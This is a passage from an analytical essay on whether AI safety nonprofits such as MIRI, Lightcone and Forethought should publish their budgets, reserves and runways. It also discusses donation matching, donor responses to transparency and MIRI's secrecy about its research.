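Lightcone had applied for a 25% match on donations, but SFF paid only half of that because Lightcone was repaying an advance on future grants. FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued to recover FTX's grants to Lightcone, and Lightcone settled for $1.7M with money advanced by Tallinn and SFF's parent organization. Until the withheld sums reach $1.29M, Tallinn pays only half of whatever SFF's evaluators recommend for Lightcone. A $1,000 donation therefore brought Lightcone $125 in matching cash and in effect took another $125 off the advance. Lightcone expected that meeting its fundraising target would nearly clear the balance.

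MIRI's match was eight times as generous, at one dollar for each dollar donated, up to $1.6M. At one point in December 2025, MIRI's total stood at $547,024, half of it from the match. A LessWrong reader worried that MIRI would lose more than $1M of SFF's matching money, promoted the fundraiser on Twitter and gave about $1,000.

Matching seems to make people more likely to give. In *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List (2007) sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past donors to a liberal US nonprofit. A random third received an ordinary appeal, and the rest received an offer to match each dollar they gave with one, two or three more. The offer raised the share who gave from 1.8% to 2.2% and the money raised per letter by 19%, from $0.81 to $0.97. The higher ratios worked no better than one to one. The lowest ratio was eight times Lightcone's, so the experiment can't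 show whether a 12.5% match has any effect, or whether Lightcone lost anything when SFF halved the match.

A match's effect also depends on whether the funder would have given the money anyway. A part-time SFF worker wrote that any unclaimed part of MIRI's match would return to Tallinn, so the condition was real, but guessed that SFF would have given MIRI somewhat, though not a lot, less if MIRI had asked for an ordinary grant. Tallinn could also give returned money to other charities, so the match may have affected his choice of groups more than his total giving.

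Even when a match is real, a particular gift may not change how much the matcher pays. MIRI's donors gave about $200,000 more than they needed to claim the full match, so if any one donor who gave less than that had given nothing, SFF would still have paid MIRI the same amount. Donors couldn't have known this when they gave, since most of the money arrived in the last week of December. Lightcone's match was much smaller, but if the June total is close to complete, its donors never came near the $2.6M limit, and every gift drew a little more from SFF.

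## Should other organizations publish the same?

A large grantmaker can ask to see an organization's accounts before it gives, but someone with $1,000 usually has to rely on what the organization publishes. Jeff Kaufman is a blogger in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. He argues in *Appealing to the Public* that nonprofits should publish more once they ask strangers for money. He compares them to young companies, which raise money from a few investors who know the founders and accept the risk, but have to disclose much more before they sell shares to the public.

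Kaufman wants a nonprofit at that stage to publish its main expenses and income, the money it has, its runway, its track record and what more money would pay for, which may be quite different from its best work. If it won't, even when people ask in the comments, he thinks it may not be ready to raise money from the public. He isn't proposing a legal requirement. He argues that charities get weaker feedback than businesses, and that even if most readers never check the figures, a few dedicated ones can check them and tell the rest.

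For six years the pseudonymous Larks was one of those dedicated readers, and wrote an annual review comparing AI safety organizations' research with their budgets. Larks also estimated how long their reserves would last, using one formula for everyone:

years of reserves = (cash + grants) ÷ (next year's budget − funding already committed per year)

An organization with $2M in hand, a $2M budget and $1M a year already promised has two years of reserves by this formula, but only one if you divide reserves by spending. Many organizations, including MIRI, sent Larks their own more complicated calculations, and some shared much less than others, so Larks called the results "suggestive only". The best practical argument for a norm is probably that runway figures are much easier to compare when every organization calculates them the same way.

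Larks eventually stopped, citing the time the review took, conflicts of interest and the growing role of large donors. Larks thought a small gift to an organization that a large funder already supports mostly replaces money the funder would have given anyway. In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he hadn't had time that year to update his own guide to nonprofits. A norm of publishing these figures would make such comparisons quicker, though someone would still have to do them.

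### Open budgets, closed results

An organization can be open about its costs while hiding what the money achieved. MIRI came close to this in November 2018, when *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explained why it would share less of its research. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as writing that most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI worried that publishing could speed up progress toward an uncontrolled superintelligence. Within a week of the update, it launched a fundraiser that disclosed its reserves, a spending forecast and two targets.

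MIRI still published some research, and the fundraiser linked to several results it described as relatively small. But donors could check MIRI's finances far better than its main work. For example, MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) said that its research had "continued apace", which outsiders had little means of checking. It also predicted that MIRI would most likely have hired six to eight researchers by the end of 2019, and by that December MIRI had hired eight.

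The policy made it hard for Larks to decide whether to donate. Funding people who say their work is too dangerous to reveal attracts charlatans, but refusing to fund them gives researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas. MIRI might also have been silent because it had produced nothing worth publishing. Larks had supported MIRI for many years but decided not to in 2018 because of the secrecy and MIRI's already large budget and reserves.

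MIRI's open finances didn't make up for its closed research, at least with this donor, and even counted against MIRI. This is somewhat reassuring about selective disclosure, since a careful reader notices what is missing. Larks suggested that major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

The argument resumed in 2025, when MIRI posted its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested giving the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still running. The request was reasonable, and MIRI could have met part of it easily, because its tax returns already show its yearly spending, though not the cost of each project.

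Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, replied that secrecy wasn't the reason MIRI didn't publish exhaustive lists. He said MIRI wants the freedom to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. Donors who want to pay for a specific, known product should give MIRI less, he wrote. This candor helps donors decide whether MIRI suits them. But his argument only justifies promising little about future projects. MIRI could report what it spent on a finished project, and what came of it, without giving up any freedom over the next one.

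The commenter answered that groups such as Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force also change their projects often and still have to explain them to donors. The commenter didn't cite any of those explanations, so it's hard to say whether they are better than MIRI's. Sabien then briefly reviewed MIRI's record. He counted the 2025 book and MIRI's Agent Foundations research, on the theory of how intelligent agents reason, as clear successes. He thought a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but produced essentially nothing.

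For a donor this was more useful than a budget table, though it was one employee's judgment and included no costs. MIRI spent about $14.5M on all its work in those two years, and the yearly totals don't show how much of that went to the failed push. Sabien also wrote that MIRI's estimates of a project's chances seem fairly well calibrated, which would mean projects it gives a 30% chance succeed about 30% of the time. MIRI could let donors check this by publishing its estimates when projects start or, for projects that have to stay secret, when they end.

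### Lightcone's estimates of its own impact

Lightcone published its costs and also tried to estimate its results. One of its largest claims for 2025 concerns *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. The AI Futures team wrote it, and Lightcone designed the website. In Lightcone's 2025 appeal, Habryka gave Lightcone about 30% of the credit, and added in a footnote that the AI Futures team's estimate was closer to 15%.

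The difference matters to his argument. Habryka compared *AI 2027* with the work of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity with a budget of about $15M. Visitors had spent about 745,000 hours on the *AI 2027* site in 2025, while 80,000 Hours had reported 579,000 hours for its own content. He reasoned that anyone who thought 80,000 Hours was worth its budget should have been willing to put $15M into *AI 2027*. Lightcone's share would then be:

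30% × $15M = $4.5M

15% × $15M = $2.25M

Habryka wrote that his figure would justify Lightcone's full budget two or three times over. The AI Futures figure is about enough to justify a $2M budget.

The choice of method matters far more. Habryka also estimated that buying the site's 10 million page views through online ads would have cost about $20M, while showing ads on the site would have earned about $20,000, a thousandth as much. He offered these figures only as rough checks, and none of them measures whether the attention did any good. He assumed it did for the calculation, but wrote that this was far from obvious.

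Habryka published the lower credit estimate, so readers can redo the sum. Although he was asking for money, he also reprinted Samin's advice against donating and a comment from Eli Rose, who used to evaluate Lightcone for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Rose was positive overall, but guessed that returns to extra money diminish perhaps three to ten times more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, and called this "a very made-up number".

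This candor makes it harder to accuse Lightcone of hiding disagreement. But both credit estimates come from groups that worked on the project, and readers impressed by the honesty may trust the other numbers too much. Lightcone's appeal also includes a table from a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey in which LessWrong did well, but the table is incomplete because Lightcone removed one lower-ranked organization at that organization's request.

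### Do donors reward openness?

Transparent charities raise more money, but it's unclear how much of this is because they are transparent. *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency* (Harris and Neely, 2021) started with over 14,000 US nonprofits and studied whether charities received more after earning a seal from GuideStar, a charity database, for sharing more information than their tax returns contain. Charities with a seal received 53% more in contributions the following year, according to The NonProfit Times' *Accountants Prove Transparency Boosts Giving*. The link between seals and contributions held when Harris and Neely controlled for size, fundraising costs and governance.

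In *Transparency boosts contributions to nonprofits*, Sato (2025) found a similar gap of 62% among 148,786 nonprofits, again with controls. Sato works for Candid, which now issues the seals. Candid estimates that the lowest seal takes about 15 minutes to earn, and it's hard to believe that so little form-filling raises donations by more than half. Charities that earn seals are probably better at fundraising in ways the controls miss. Harris and Neely found that transparent charities tend to have stronger governance, better performance and more professional staff.

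Haque (2026), in *Do Nonprofit Ratings Help Donors Make Better Decisions?*, found a much smaller difference using more than a million yearly records from 2014 to 2018. Charities with any seal received about 7% more in donations, though those with the top seal received 34% more than unrated ones. Donors didn't penalize badly performing charities that held a seal. If a published budget became a similar badge, donors might reward organizations for having one without reading it.

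There is better evidence that donors dislike overhead, meaning costs such as administration and fundraising. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*, Uri Gneezy describes a randomized experiment in which an education foundation asked 40,000 people who had given to similar causes to help fund a $20,000 program. It sent 10,000 an ordinary appeal and told the rest that a donor had already given $10,000. It described this gift to one group as seed money, to another as a matching grant, and to the third as covering all the overhead. The overhead offer raised the most, mainly because more people gave. According to Peer-to-Peer Forum, it increased the share of people who gave by 80% and total donations by 75%.

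Random assignment means the wording caused the difference. But the foundation didn't show anyone a budget, so MIRI can't use the experiment to estimate how many donors it loses by publishing that about 32% of its spending goes to Operations. The experiment does suggest that a norm of publishing breakdowns would tempt organizations to label costs as programs or to cut support staff they need.

### What a norm would cost

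Publishing the figures takes little time. MIRI's breakdown for 2026 fits in a footnote, and although Lightcone's appeal runs to almost 15,000 words, most of them are about its work and impact. Answering questions afterward probably takes longer.

Publishing staff costs is a bigger problem for small teams because it can reveal individual salaries. If an organization has two employees, anyone who knows one salary can work out the other from the staff total. Balsa Research, a shipping-policy group that Mowshowitz helps run, told readers in December 2026 that a national security analyst would cost about $150,000 a year, so the public will have a good idea of the analyst's pay before Balsa hires one. Publishing a budget reveals less about the pay of leaders at larger charities, because Form 990 already lists it. One of MIRI's critics on the Effective Altruism Forum brought up Yudkowsky's salary.

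Publishing a budget can also invite pressure to cut pay. One reader, for example, suggested halving Lightcone's salaries. Some MIRI staff had asked for low salaries to keep its costs down, but MIRI concluded in 2018 that the inconvenience to them no longer made sense for an organization of its size.

Publishing a short runway may weaken an organization's bargaining position. In 2024 Lightcone asked many of Lighthaven's clients for the most they would pay, estimated what the event would cost to host, and charged the midpoint between the two. A client who knows that Lightcone has less than a month of money might hold out for a lower price. But one reader of the 2024 appeal argued that Lightcone should charge regular clients nearly their maximum, because they would lose a good venue if it closed.

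A long runway can make funders less willing to give to an organization. *The commons without the tragedy*, the website of Lightcone's grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons, describes how each funder wants to give last, since money from others frees up its own for causes that only it cares about. Published reserves make waiting easier. Larks also described an extreme case. If donors want charities to hold less money than the charities want, a charity may cut its activities to make the money last, and donors may then expect it to hold even less, until it does nothing at all. If donors give elsewhere because an organization has plenty of money, the organization loses out, but the donors are using the information as they should.

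These drawbacks mostly come from publishing detailed breakdowns and reserves. They are a good reason not to demand line-item budgets from every organization, but a weaker reason for an organization to keep its reserves private while asking the public for money.

### What other organizations publish

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) comes close to what Kaufman wants. Forethought, which researches how to handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, published a baseline budget of $4.1M for 2026 and an expansion budget of $5.1M. It said it had enough money to cover the baseline until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4M to continue the baseline until June 2027, or $3.9M to fund the expansion until then.

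Readers can roughly check this request, since six and a half months at $4.1M a year cost about $2.2M. Forethought calculated its gap from its spending rate at the end of 2026, which would explain why it asked for slightly more if spending grows during the year. The budgets assume the equivalent of 12.9 and 16.0 full-time staff, so each additional person corresponds to about $320,000 a year in total costs. That figure includes programs and overhead, so readers can't infer much about salaries from it.

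Balsa's letter is more specific about what donations would buy. Balsa asked for $250,000 to keep running and hire an editor, or $650,000 to grow as fast as it thought realistic. Two analysts and a part-time legislative drafter would cost about $380,000, nearly all of the difference. But the part of the letter on funding doesn't give Balsa's reserves, so a donor can't tell how soon Balsa needs the money.

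Some disclosures are about where money comes from. In *We are committed to transparency*, the AI safety group FAR.AI promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from consulting for commercial AI developers, and caps revenue from such developers at 10%. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action, an AI safety group that has passed at least $5.5M from anonymous donors to political campaign groups. Publishing a budget and runway wouldn't answer that criticism, because neither identifies the donors.

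Many organizations raise most of their money from a handful of grantmakers, so they have less reason to publish anything and can disclose privately instead. Lightcone Commons gives funders access to every application and almost every evaluation before they commit any money. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders let them direct. Organizations can tell funders and evaluators about salaries, weak finances or dangerous research that they wouldn't want to make public.

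Private disclosure to evaluators is close to what Larks suggested for MIRI, but it does little for small donors unless the evaluators publish their reasons. Evaluators who know an organization well are also often its friends. Habryka writes that about half of SFF's evaluators have historically had to recuse themselves from recommending money to Lightcone. Private disclosure therefore works better alongside public figures than in place of them, at least when an organization also asks the public to give.

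### Figures a donor could check

An organization could avoid most of the costs of disclosure and still give donors enough to check it a year later:

| What to publish | What a donor can check a year later |
|---|---|
| Planned spending for the next calendar year, and anything the plan leaves out | Whether the organization kept to its budget |
| Reserves it is free to spend, on a stated date | Whether the money lasted as long as expected |
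| Income it expects without new donations, such as promised grants and program revenue | Whether the funding gap was real |
| What it would do at two levels of donations, including at least one result with a date | Whether it did what donors paid for |

This fits in a paragraph and doesn't reveal anyone's salary. The dated result is included because an organization could report all the other figures accurately and still achieve nothing. It can be as simple as MIRI's prediction of six to eight hires. Repeating last year's figures next to the actual ones would also save donors from searching through old posts, and would make misses like MIRI's recent ones harder to overlook.

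A donor can then use simple arithmetic:

reserves at the end of the year = reserves at the start + all income − spending

MIRI had about $26M available after the large gifts of early 2026. If it spends the $8M it planned and receives nothing else, it should have about $18M at the end of the year. If it reports $14M, donors will know to ask about the other $4M.
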